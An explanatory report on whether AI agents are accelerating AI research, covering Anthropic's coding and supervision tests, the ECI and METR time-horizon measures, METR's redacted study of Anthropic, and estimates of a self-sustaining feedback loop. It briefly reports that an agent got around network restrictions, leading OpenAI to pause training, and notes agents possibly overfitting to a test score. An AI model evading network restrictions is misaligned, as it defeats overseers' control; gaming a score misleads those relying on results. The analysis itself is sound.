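Session ratings can change because researchers give agents different work. A controlled test avoids this by giving every model the same task. Anthropic asks each model it releases to make code that trains a small AI system run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

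If the original code took 100 minutes to run, Opus 4 would have cut that to 33 minutes, the researcher to 25, and Mythos Preview to just under two. The researcher could presumably get further with a week instead of a day, so 25 minutes isn't a human limit. But in under a year, Claude has clearly gone from roughly matching a day of skilled work on this task to far exceeding it.

Anthropic warns against treating the 52 figure as a speed-up of real training, because the result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Code for a frontier model probably leaves much less, since engineers have strong reasons to make it efficient before spending heavily to run it. Even if Claude made all of a company's training code faster, that would be a one-time increase in how much training the company's chips can do.

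In April 2026, Anthropic published a test in which the agents did more of the research themselves. They worked on an open problem in AI safety, which is whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The problem matters because people may eventually have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The agents worked in parallel, proposing and testing hypotheses and sharing their findings with each other.

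Anthropic scored the results by how much of a performance gap the agents closed. The bottom of the gap is how well the weak supervisor does on its own, and the top is how well the strong model does when it trains on correct answers. The share recovered is

(result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, a method that scored 70% would recover half of the gap. Two researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, which would be a score of about 65% in this example. The agents recovered 97%, which would be about 79%.

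The agents worked for 800 hours in total, while two people working full time for a week put in about 80. The researchers might also have closed more of the gap with ten times as many hours. But the agents used only about $18,000 of computing power, or $22.50 an hour, and they could work in parallel. A company that wants ten weeks of work done in one week can start more agents far more easily than it can hire and train more researchers.

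More seriously, the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. This might be because agents that run many experiments against the same score may find a method that suits the test setup and little else. The method could also have depended on the size of the models. Either way, closing 97% of the gap on the test problem doesn't mean the agents solved 97% of the problem Anthropic cares about.

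The agents designed every experiment themselves, so the test covered more than coding. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and finding an important question whose answers can be scored clearly is often a large part of research.

### Tests of research judgement

Anthropic also tried to test whether Claude can choose a good direction. It collected 129 moments from coding sessions between January and March 2026 in which a researcher, working with Claude on an open-ended problem, took a detour before getting back on track. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

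With 129 moments, the margin of error on each of these percentages is 8 or 9 points. The newer model is probably better, but the true improvement could be much smaller or larger than 13 points.

Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researchers had chosen badly, so a score of 64% doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than they do. In the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If every decision were one of these two kinds and the percentages held, Claude would win more than half the time only if more than two-thirds of the researchers' decisions were bad. If one in ten were bad, Claude would win about 24% of the time.

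Hindsight affects both results, because the judge knew how the researcher's choice had turned out, while nobody had tried the model's suggestion. An untested idea looks better when the researcher's choice turned out to be a detour, and riskier when that choice worked. The 64% probably overstates how well Claude did, and the 20% may understate it. Anthropic ran the check that produced the 20% to see whether the judge simply prefers whatever a Claude model proposes, and the low score suggests that it doesn't.

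The comparison between models is more convincing, because they all faced the same moments. Claude seems to be getting better at suggesting a way out when a researcher is stuck. It could be useful as a second opinion, but researchers don't know at the time which of their decisions are detours. They would have to tell the good suggestions from the bad ones, which takes the judgement Claude is supposed to provide.

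Evidence from outside the developers is less favourable. In independent case studies published in July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues found that agents could do the engineering, but the original researchers rejected the results. A handful of cases is too few to show how often this happens, and researchers may be hard on work that departs from their own approach. But they can judge better than an AI whether a result answers the question, even when the code runs and the write-up looks reasonable.

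Agents do better when someone already knows the right answer. In a benchmark called CORE-Bench, a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. The success rate rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. Reproducing a paper is useful and often tedious work, but someone has already decided what to measure and which finding is worth reporting. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied seem to have struggled with those decisions and not with the engineering.

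### From better scores to faster research

Tests that avoid both fixed goals and AI judges are hard to design. Anthropic can score the training-code task with a timer because it has fixed the goal in advance. It has no such measure for judgement, so it has to rely on people, who are slow and expensive, or on another model. The easiest results to trust are therefore about execution, while the evidence about choosing research directions depends on an AI's opinion.

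An AI judge could also exaggerate the trend. Newer models may be better at describing their work as well as at doing it. If the judge relies on those descriptions, some of the apparent improvement could come from more persuasive writing. This is less of a problem for Anthropic's session ratings when engineers complain about mistakes, because the record includes their complaints. It could matter a lot when nobody notices the mistake.

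Selection can also mislead people even when every result is accurate. Anthropic was open about choosing moments when researchers had gone wrong, and it published the less flattering comparison. But a company also decides which demonstrations to publish. The supervision project shows that agents can complete such a project, but not how often they would succeed on other problems. A research manager deciding how much work to hand over needs to know the success rate across all the problems agents attempt, including unpublished ones.

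*When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), concludes that the existing evidence, including benchmarks, isn't sufficient to measure or forecast the automation of AI research. That seems right for the pace of research, but the tests are good evidence that agents have become much better at carrying out experiments. To estimate the pace of research from the test results, we would need to know how much of a project consists of work like the tasks tested.

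If a team spends three weeks turning a vague problem into one with a clear score and one week solving it, an agent that solves it in an afternoon shortens the project from four weeks to just over three. The test measures only the solving, which becomes roughly ten times as fast, while the whole project becomes about 1.3 times as fast. The team could gain more by choosing problems that already have a clear score, but those may not be the problems holding back the next model.

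## Whether AI progress has sped up, and how much of that is due to AI

If AI makes research at the developers faster, their models should sooner or later improve faster too. Test scores measure that improvement more directly than counts of code or agent hours, which can be padded without helping a model solve harder problems. But scores on different tests aren't comparable, and models soon reach the top score on any single test. To compare the pace in 2026 with the pace in 2023, researchers mostly rely on two measures that span many tests, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon.

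### How the two measures work

The ECI gives each model one score based on many benchmarks, which are sets of test problems with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Epoch AI assumes that each model has a capability *C*, that each benchmark has a difficulty *D* on the same scale, and that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *a* is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Epoch AI chooses the values that best fit all the results it has. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should get half the problems right. If *a* were 0.1, a model 10 points above the benchmark's difficulty would get 73% right, and one 40 points above would get 98%.

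The index can compare an old model with a new one even if they weren't tested on the same benchmarks, as long as models in between were tested on some of the benchmarks used for each. But a benchmark on which every new model scores 98% hardly helps to rank them, so the index needs a steady supply of harder ones. The size of a point is also a convention. When a developer gains points twice as fast, the odds that its models solve a given problem grow at twice the rate, but the models' usefulness doesn't necessarily grow twice as fast.

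METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR combined three sets of tasks to cover a wide range of difficulty. One has 66 small steps that take software developers between 1 and 30 seconds, and another has research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. METR has models attempt the tasks and fits a curve to show how each model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. foxphilip's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* defines a model's time horizon as the task length at which it has a chosen chance of success, usually 50% or 80%.

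For example, a model has a 50% time horizon of two hours if it completes 90% of 10-minute tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 10% of 24-hour tasks. These times are how long the tasks would take a person. The model may need only five minutes for a two-hour task.

### A faster trend that began before coding agents

The best ECI score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI found that the best score grew by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. A later update puts the rate at 14 points a year since September 2024, and the gain from GPT-5 to Astra works out to about 16 points a year. So progress in the best models sped up once, from roughly 8 points a year to 15, and has been fairly steady since.

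Coding agents can't have caused that acceleration, because it began ten months before Anthropic released even a preview of Claude Code. Popst, a commenter on the AI Alignment Forum, estimates that the acceleration began at least 18 months before AI gave researchers any real help with their code.

Epoch AI fitted several curves to past results, including a straight line and one that bends upward, and checked how well each predicted results it had held back. The ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks all accelerated, but WeirdML, which tests models on unusual machine-learning problems, did not. Epoch AI concluded from this analysis that reasoning models were the likely cause of the acceleration. In the same months, developers also began to use much more computing power for reinforcement learning and to let models reason for longer before answering, so it is hard to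 say which of these changes mattered most.

Time horizons have also grown faster. In January 2026 METR calculated that the 50% horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months over 2019–2025. It later corrected its method, which lowered some recent values by up to 20%. The UK government's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have since put the doubling time at about four months. That rate is consistent with the ECI. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon, so 15 points a year would be three doublings, or one every four months.

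METR can no longer reliably measure the longest time horizons. It put the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warned that capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. To test week-long tasks, METR would have to pay skilled people to spend weeks on them, and with only a few such tasks, one or two lucky successes would change the result a lot. So time horizons are least informative about the newest models, which developers built with the most help from AI.

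### What a steady trend can hide

Cunningham and colleagues note that the share of OpenAI's research computing power used to run coding models grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026, but the ECI, which has risen steadily since 2024, did not accelerate again in that time. This might suggest that coding agents have added nothing, though research takes months to reach a released model, so some of the effect may not have appeared yet.

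But the index may have kept rising steadily only because of AI. New improvements get harder to find, so the pace should fall unless something offsets this. If AI now multiplies the pace of progress by 1.8, a trend of 15 points a year would have been about 8 points a year without it (15 / 1.8 = 8.3), assuming the pace is proportional to AI's contribution. The graph would look the same whether agents made up for fading gains from reasoning models or contributed nothing while those gains continued.

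To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know how many people and chips a developer used and where its improvements came from. METR obtained much of this information from Anthropic in the autumn of 2026.

### METR's study of Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, contributing the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but used free access to Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. Anthropic provided scores for unreleased models, figures for headcount, efficiency gains, spending on agents and the computing power used for each kind of training, and records of which staff were responsible for which advances. METR also held about 15 interviews, although the most sensitive topics were off limits.

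The study's main public evidence is the AECI, a version of Epoch AI's ECI to which Anthropic has added its own benchmarks. The two aren't directly comparable. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, couldn't find a clear explanation of the difference, but in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration* he guesses that the AECI contains more coding and agent tasks, while difficult mathematics has more influence on the ECI. If so, the AECI is arguably the better index for this question, because coding and agent skills are the ones that help build the next model.

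METR estimates that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's finding that benchmarks rose as much in a year as they had in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025. *dprkay's Shortform* (LessWrong, 2026) puts the recent trend on METR's graph at 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before October 2025.

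METR's result depends partly on models that the public can't use. Three of them, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4 in METR's naming, finished training between July and October. Anthropic's system card for its small model Haiku 5.5 had estimated an acceleration of 1.7 times, and Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The blogger thezvi acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with only the public models, one could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos and then continued at the old pace.

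The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty within one method of analysis. When METR tried other reasonable methods, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. That estimate may be lower because the index understates how fast Anthropic was improving before October 2025, which would mean 1.9 is too high. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. The comparison with them would then be misleading, and 1.9 could still be right.

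METR judges that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Most but not all of the staff on the project share this view. METR had thought a large acceleration would be surprising, because of diminishing returns and because progress depends on computing power. Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to thezvi.

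### How METR arrived at AI as the main cause

METR is confident that the acceleration wasn't caused by faster growth in the computing power used for training. Anthropic uses more of it every year, but it did so before October 2025 as well. Steady growth would normally give steady improvement, so computing power could explain the change only if it had started growing faster. METR could check this because it had figures for both main stages of training, pretraining (in which a model learns to predict text) and reinforcement learning. Outsiders can't repeat the check, and it doesn't cover the chips used for experiments, which are a separate input.

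METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. This judgement is very uncertain, and METR could publish only part of its basis. AI still contributed mostly by assisting Anthropic's researchers, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. METR considers the interviews and surveys consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress.

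Informal Slack polls of staff would alone support a much larger claim, but METR gives them very little weight because people answered them with little effort. Staff with access to the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. That was twice what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

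If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). By Greenblatt's rule, that requires a researcher uplift of about 3.7. This uplift is far below 12. It is higher than the code records from the spring suggest, but the models have improved since then. METR's guess is therefore plausible given the other evidence, but only if AI helps researchers with much more than code.

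The 80% figure also applies only to the end of the period. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. Multiplying the whole year's acceleration by 80% would therefore overstate AI's contribution.

### What outsiders cannot check

METR's full report ran to about 100 pages before Anthropic redacted parts of it. METR considers some of the redactions hard even to describe without revealing the redacted information. METR had permission to publish its main conclusions and to list which important evidence it couldn't discuss. In a few cases, Anthropic also withheld information it considered too sensitive to share with METR.

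Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In the post that ETV Bharat reproduced, he defends them on commercial grounds and because helping other developers go faster would increase the risks METR is worried about. He says many of METR's conclusions match his own and has promised a report with Anthropic's analysis. Naam considers the redactions irresponsible for a company that says it is about to reach a threshold where AI doubles its pace, and points out that OpenAI has published much more about how its agents perform.

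McCandlish's argument is reasonable for details of training methods. It is weaker for totals such as quarterly research headcount, which would help outsiders judge the rival explanations but be of little use to a competitor.

The public evidence is probably weaker than the evidence METR relied on. thezvi reads METR as implying this, and concludes that the full case for acceleration is stronger than the graph. That may be right, because METR's staff expected little acceleration and changed their minds after seeing the internal data. But METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers are also unsure how to fit it together, so people who saw all of it might still disagree.

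### Whether Anthropic was catching up

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist raises perhaps the best objection to METR's attribution. Epoch AI's public index shows that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor, but not until late 2025. Each company has therefore had only one such acceleration, and nobody credits coding agents for OpenAI's, because agents weren't good enough in 2024. The simplest explanation might be that Anthropic got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning as OpenAI, but a year later.

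This would also explain why the best score on the ECI has kept rising at the same rate. OpenAI also has capable agents and uses them heavily, so if agents had doubled the pace at Anthropic, OpenAI would probably have sped up a second time. Naam agrees that much of Anthropic's gain came from catching up.

METR and nostalgebraist both think that causes other than AI were important in late 2025. They mainly disagree about what has kept the pace high since then. If the cause was a new method, the gains should fade as Anthropic exhausts the easy improvements, but if the cause is AI, the pace should hold up or increase as the models get better. METR mentions signs that some growth rates have risen further recently, which favours the AI explanation, but the period is short and the public has only a few models to judge from.

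Popst suggests that the industry's acceleration may be temporary for a related reason. A company that spends very little on a training method can easily spend ten times as much the next year, but it can't keep doing this once the method takes up most of its budget. *METR Time Horizons*, a post that estimates that horizons now grow tenfold a year, suggests that models' use of more computing power to answer each question may have temporarily boosted the trend.

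METR's finding about computing power doesn't by itself rule out this explanation. Total training computing power could grow at its usual rate while a rising share of it goes to a newer method that achieves more per chip. METR had separate figures for each kind of training, so it should have been able to see such a shift, but readers of the public report can't.

### Staff and spending

Anthropic's workforce also grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026. Having several times as many researchers could easily make a noticeable difference, though many of the new employees don't do research. The company was also already growing fast before October 2025, so hiring would have had to speed up further to change the trend. METR had data on headcount and attributes most of the acceleration to AI, so it presumably didn't find that hiring explained it.

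The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano are less convinced. According to Naam, they find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, and they do not determine how much of it came from AI.

The effect of AI is hard to separate from the effect of spending. An analysis of inputs could count Anthropic's heavy use of Claude as spending, even though running agents is how AI speeds up research. So if an economist attributed most of the acceleration to spending and METR attributed most of it to AI, both could be describing the same thing. Their conclusions would conflict only if the extra money went mainly to people, data and experiments that Anthropic would have paid for without agents.

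### Gains that tests exaggerate

Even a real acceleration in test scores could overstate how much faster models are improving. Developers train models on tasks that a computer can score, and benchmarks mostly use the same kind of task. As developers use more reinforcement learning, scores on these tasks may rise faster than other abilities. METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks for this reason, and it lists the AECI's focus on checkable tasks among the reasons its estimate might be too high. It also notes that the index has sometimes grown more slowly than models' real-world impact, which would make the estimate too low.

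Naam's data from real work give some reason to doubt task lengths estimated from capability scores. Todd used AECI scores to estimate that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours on their own. Naam finds that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusts for ambiguous or impossible requests, and about nine minutes at Google. Todd's figure may refer to a lower success rate, which would explain part of the difference. But Naam calculates that even at 80% success, estimates from the ECI are 33 times as long as the tasks agents complete at OpenAI and 41 times as long as at Google.

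If agents had always been 33 times worse at real work than in tests, the trend would be unaffected. The gap matters for claims of acceleration if it is growing, and Naam says it is. He calculates that the length of real tasks agents could handle at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's horizons would predict. Harder assignments may again explain part of this, but the slower growth is also consistent with models improving fastest on what benchmarks measure.

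The choice of benchmarks can also change the result. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which proposes using the slope of the ECI as a warning sign, cites evidence that the slope depends little on which benchmarks are included. But the choice mattered for Mythos Preview. Todd reports that outside estimates put the model on the existing trend of Epoch AI's index, while on Anthropic's index it represented about six months of progress in two months. Most benchmarks were too easy for the model, which made its score less certain, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the model's system card.

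*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* suggests also checking whether progress on benchmarks related to AI research has accelerated. This would help show whether models have got better at the work that could speed up their own development. But it wouldn't prove that they had sped it up, because a developer can train a model to do well on these benchmarks without using it for research.

### One large jump, and when models appear

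A single large improvement can look like a lasting acceleration. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.7 gives the company's earlier trend as about 13.6 points a year. It puts Mythos Preview 5.8 points above that trend, or about five months ahead, but puts Opus 4.7, which was released later, only 1 point above it. Mythos belongs to a new family of more capable models, so the jump may reflect a one-time change in the kind of model Anthropic trains. If a company usually gains 15 points a year and a new model family adds a one-time 6 points, its progress that year will look 1.4 times as fast, even if its research hasn't sped up.

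METR argues that the data don't fit a jump alone. dprkay redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits quite well. On this reading, progress still sped up, but by a factor of less than 1.9. This would also fit with Mythos helping to build its successors, though dprkay would expect a fairly long delay between getting a new model and seeing its effect on later ones.

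Adding models to the index earlier in their development can also make progress look faster. Suppose a company normally adds models when it releases them, then starts adding them two months before release. Over the next 12 months, the index will record 14 months of progress, so the pace will appear to be about 1.17 times as fast. This couldn't explain a doubling, but it could account for part of the difference between estimates with and without unreleased models.

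### The effect of the 2026 pauses

The pauses in the summer and autumn of 2026 probably made progress look slower than it otherwise would have. OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August and also restricted Astra. Anthropic reported at the end of August that it had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

Restrictions and pauses have had only a small effect on the published trends so far. OpenAI's best score rose by 17 points in the 13 months between GPT-5 and Astra, or about 16 points a year. If the restrictions delayed Astra by a month, the pace without them would have been 17 points a year. At Anthropic, if all work had stopped for one month in twelve, a measured acceleration of 1.9 would correspond to about 2.1 in the months when work continued. But the company paused only some of its training and finished three new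 models between July and October, so the true correction must be smaller.

Later data will be harder to interpret. After an agent got around network restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. If the best public score stops rising for a few months, research may have slowed, or developers may be keeping their best models to themselves. If they then release those models and the score jumps, it could look as though AI had suddenly sped up research. Scores for unreleased models, dated by when training finished, would avoid some of this confusion, but only the developers have them.

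### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, with automation substantially responsible. Its statements about that threshold changed a good deal during 2026. The figures for the Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 cards come from thezvi's reporting.

| Document | Pace of progress |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview system card, April | Trend bends upward because of human research; AI makes progress less than twice as fast |
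| Risk report, August | AI makes research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card, September | At least 1.5 times as fast |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7 times as fast |
| Stock-market filing, 10 November | Threshold met, counting expected progress |

These statements don't contradict METR's finding. Researchers did much of the work behind Mythos Preview in 2025, and METR also thinks other causes were important that year. "At least 1.5" is only a minimum, and 1.7 is well within METR's confidence interval.

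But the August report was less informative than it could have been. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with the private one that METR read. The private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

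"Not yet by a factor of 2" therefore probably described the central estimate accurately, but it hid how close that estimate was to 2 and how uncertain the company was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. METR also considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

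No available measure is precise enough to distinguish a 1.9-fold speedup from a doubling. The choice of baseline alone could decide whether the pace has doubled. If the recent pace is 29 points a year, it is 1.9 times a baseline of 15 but 2.1 times the 13.6 in the Opus 4.7 card, although Anthropic may have changed the index between the two. The result also depends on how much of the increase has to come from AI. METR's central figures imply that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is a substantial part of a doubling but not all of it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the study and Anthropic's policy and thought that the company had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic reached the same conclusion in a filing five days after the study came out.

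Amodei has described the pace as "drastically faster". That seems fair if Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before, but exaggerated if it is improving them 1.3 times as fast, which would not surprise METR. Neither the system cards nor METR's study rules out the lower figure. But scores lag behind the research that produces them, so the measured pace doesn't yet include whatever Model 4 is now contributing to its successor.

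## Whether the speed-up sustains itself

Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before, and METR guesses that AI is the main reason. The pace could now settle at its new level, as it would after any good new tool. Or each better model could speed up research enough to make the next improvement larger still. Cunningham and colleagues call this second possibility a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI is enough to keep progress accelerating without any growth in staff, training chips or other outside inputs.

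People often take internal indicators as signs that a self-sustaining speed-up has begun. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, the phrase "recursive self-improvement" took off on social media after Anthropic published its chart of code per engineer. When Anthropic acknowledged that its pace might have doubled, Woodhouse concluded in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* that the company had largely met its own definition of the term. But a pace that has doubled once may not rise again. The economist Robin Hanson notes in Overcoming Bias' *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* that some people interpret METR's finding as a one-time jump.

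The term causes some of the confusion. A METR (2026) note by two members of Cunningham's group points out that some people use it whenever models help build models, while others reserve it for fully autonomous progress or for growth faster than exponential.

Full automation wouldn't guarantee a self-sustaining acceleration either. Cunningham and colleagues show that even fully automated research can slow down if each improvement is harder to find than the last. This contradicts the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 argument that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Conversely, the acceleration could sustain itself while people still do part of the work, if AI helps them enough.

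### The strength of the loop

The strength of the loop depends on how much effective research input (people, agents and chips for experiments, taken together) rises when models improve, and on how much models improve when research input rises. Suppose a 1% improvement in models raises research input by 0.4%, and a 1% rise in research input improves models by 0.5%. The strength of the loop is the product of these two responses, 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so each 1% improvement in models leads to a further 0.2% improvement.

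At a strength of 0.2, an initial gain of 1 leads to a further gain of 0.2, then 0.04, then 0.008. The total approaches 1 / (1 − 0.2) = 1.25, so the loop adds about a quarter to the original gain. At a strength of 1.2, the successive gains are 1, 1.2, 1.44 and 1.73, and they keep growing as long as the strength stays above 1.

If the strength is below 1, AI's help can't keep the pace of progress rising by itself. Progress still continues, because developers keep hiring researchers and buying chips, which improve their models as they did before.

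It would be hard to tell from a few model releases whether the strength of a company's feedback was above or below 1. At a strength of 0.9, the first three gains are 1, 0.9 and 0.81, and at 1.05 they are 1, 1.05 and 1.10. The capability indices are too noisy to distinguish these reliably, even though the total gain is limited to 10 at a strength of 0.9 and unlimited at 1.05.

The time each round of the loop takes also matters. If one round takes six months and the strength is 1.2, the sixth gain comes two and a half years after the first and is about 2.5 times as large. That acceleration would be remarkable, but it would take years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can be faster than exponential without rising towards infinity at a fixed date. Such a rise would require the time per round to fall rapidly towards zero, which is hard to imagine while developers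 still have to train each new model.

### A rough estimate from public data

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the loop's strength from three numbers. They assume that research input has tripled each year, and that algorithmic efficiency has too, meaning that a developer needs a third as much computing power each year to train a model of a given capability. In proportional terms, research input and efficiency have therefore risen one for one. They also estimate that a model gains about 6.5 ECI points when efficiency rises by a factor of *e*, or about 2.7. So

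loop strength = 1 × 6.5 × (proportional rise in research input per ECI point)

They have almost no direct evidence for the last number, so they calculate how large it would have to be for the strength to reach 1. One more ECI point would need to raise research input by 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

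For comparison, they use the fourfold gain in output from Anthropic's staff poll. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet alongside Claude Code, when AI's benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above that model. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded, which makes the loop's strength about 0.56. They conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration but seems to be strengthening.

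The poll probably overstates the gain, and staff are only part of research input. Kwa's central estimate of researcher uplift is 2.5, and Greenblatt gives labour a weight of 0.55. With those numbers the strength is only about 0.2. But other assumptions that aren't absurd put it above 1:

| Assumptions | Loop strength | Total from an initial gain of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold gain, counted in full | 0.56 | 2.29 |
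| Fourfold gain, labour weighted at 0.55 | 0.31 | 1.45 |
| 2.5-fold gain, labour weighted at 0.55 | 0.20 | 1.26 |
| Fourfold gain, counted in full, all from the last 8 points | 1.13 | No limit |
| Fourfold gain, counted in full, with efficiency rising tenfold a year | 1.18 | No limit |

The calculation averages the gain over all 16 points, but the loop's current strength depends on what the latest points add. If the first eight points didn't help and the last eight provided the whole fourfold gain, each of those eight added 19%. The true figure for the latest points is probably between the average and 19%, since Anthropic's code per engineer began to rise in 2025 but rose much faster in 2026. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the response is probably rising, which is why they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

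The assumption about algorithms matters about as much. Published estimates of algorithmic efficiency gains range from about threefold to tenfold a year. The threefold figure fits the ECI better. At 6.5 points per factor of *e*, it adds about 7 points a year, and four- or fivefold annual growth in training computing power adds another 9 or 10. The total is close to the 15 points a year that Epoch AI measured. Tenfold progress would imply about 25 points a year, unless the growth of training runs has slowed.

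With the 2.5-fold gain, the loop's strength is 0.86 even if the efficiency assumption and the timing of the gain are both as favourable as in the last two rows of the table. The strength is therefore probably below 1, but the data are too rough to rule out a value of 1 or more. The METR note describes the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest another way to estimate the missing number, from what developers spend. If companies divide their research budgets sensibly, the share they spend on running AI for research shows how much that AI contributes. The response of research input to one more ECI point is then this share multiplied by a number between 0.15 and 0.3, which measures how much a better model is worth compared with more copies of the current one. If 10% of the budget goes on running AI, the strength of the loop is between 0.1 and 0.2. For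 the strength to reach 1, the share would have to be at least half, and at the low end of the range even 100% wouldn't quite be enough. No developer publishes the share, but the proportion of OpenAI's research computing power that goes to coding models has risen 100-fold, which suggests that the share is rising fast.

Both methods leave out financial feedback. A better model brings in revenue or investment, which pays for more chips to build an even better model. Cunningham and colleagues think this is already happening at individual companies, and in principle it could push the total feedback above 1 when research alone would not. They left it out of their calculation mainly for simplicity, and because larger economic feedback is slower.

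### Why research gets harder

Naam argues that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If break-even is 1, its present strength is between 0.1 and 0.2, in line with the lower estimates above. He cites OpenAI's data showing that agents seldom finish longer tasks alone, and Anthropic's automation index, which records no fully autonomous work. He expects AI to improve itself autonomously at some point, but he thinks a runaway would require accelerating returns and probably a major conceptual breakthrough.

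Naam's main economic argument, as summarised by Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion, which published it, is that each increase in capability should produce a smaller speed-up than the one before, and that accelerating progress will take exponentially more computing power and money. His conclusion depends on those returns continuing to diminish as agents take over more of the work, which may not happen. An agent that often needs help within an hour can't contribute much alone, but one that could reliably finish a month's project might add a great deal, even if it scored only a few points higher. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next.

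Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach a similar conclusion from research spending. According to Noahpinion, they find that progress has accelerated but each unit of it has cost more than the last. They also estimate an economic model of the loop and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Projecting this forward requires assuming that the relation between spending and progress will stay much the same once agents do most of the research.

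Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports that Epoch AI found the cost of training frontier language models has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, if a company gains the same number of ECI points every year, a point that costs $10 million in training this year will cost $35 million next year. Meanwhile, the price of matching any fixed level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year.

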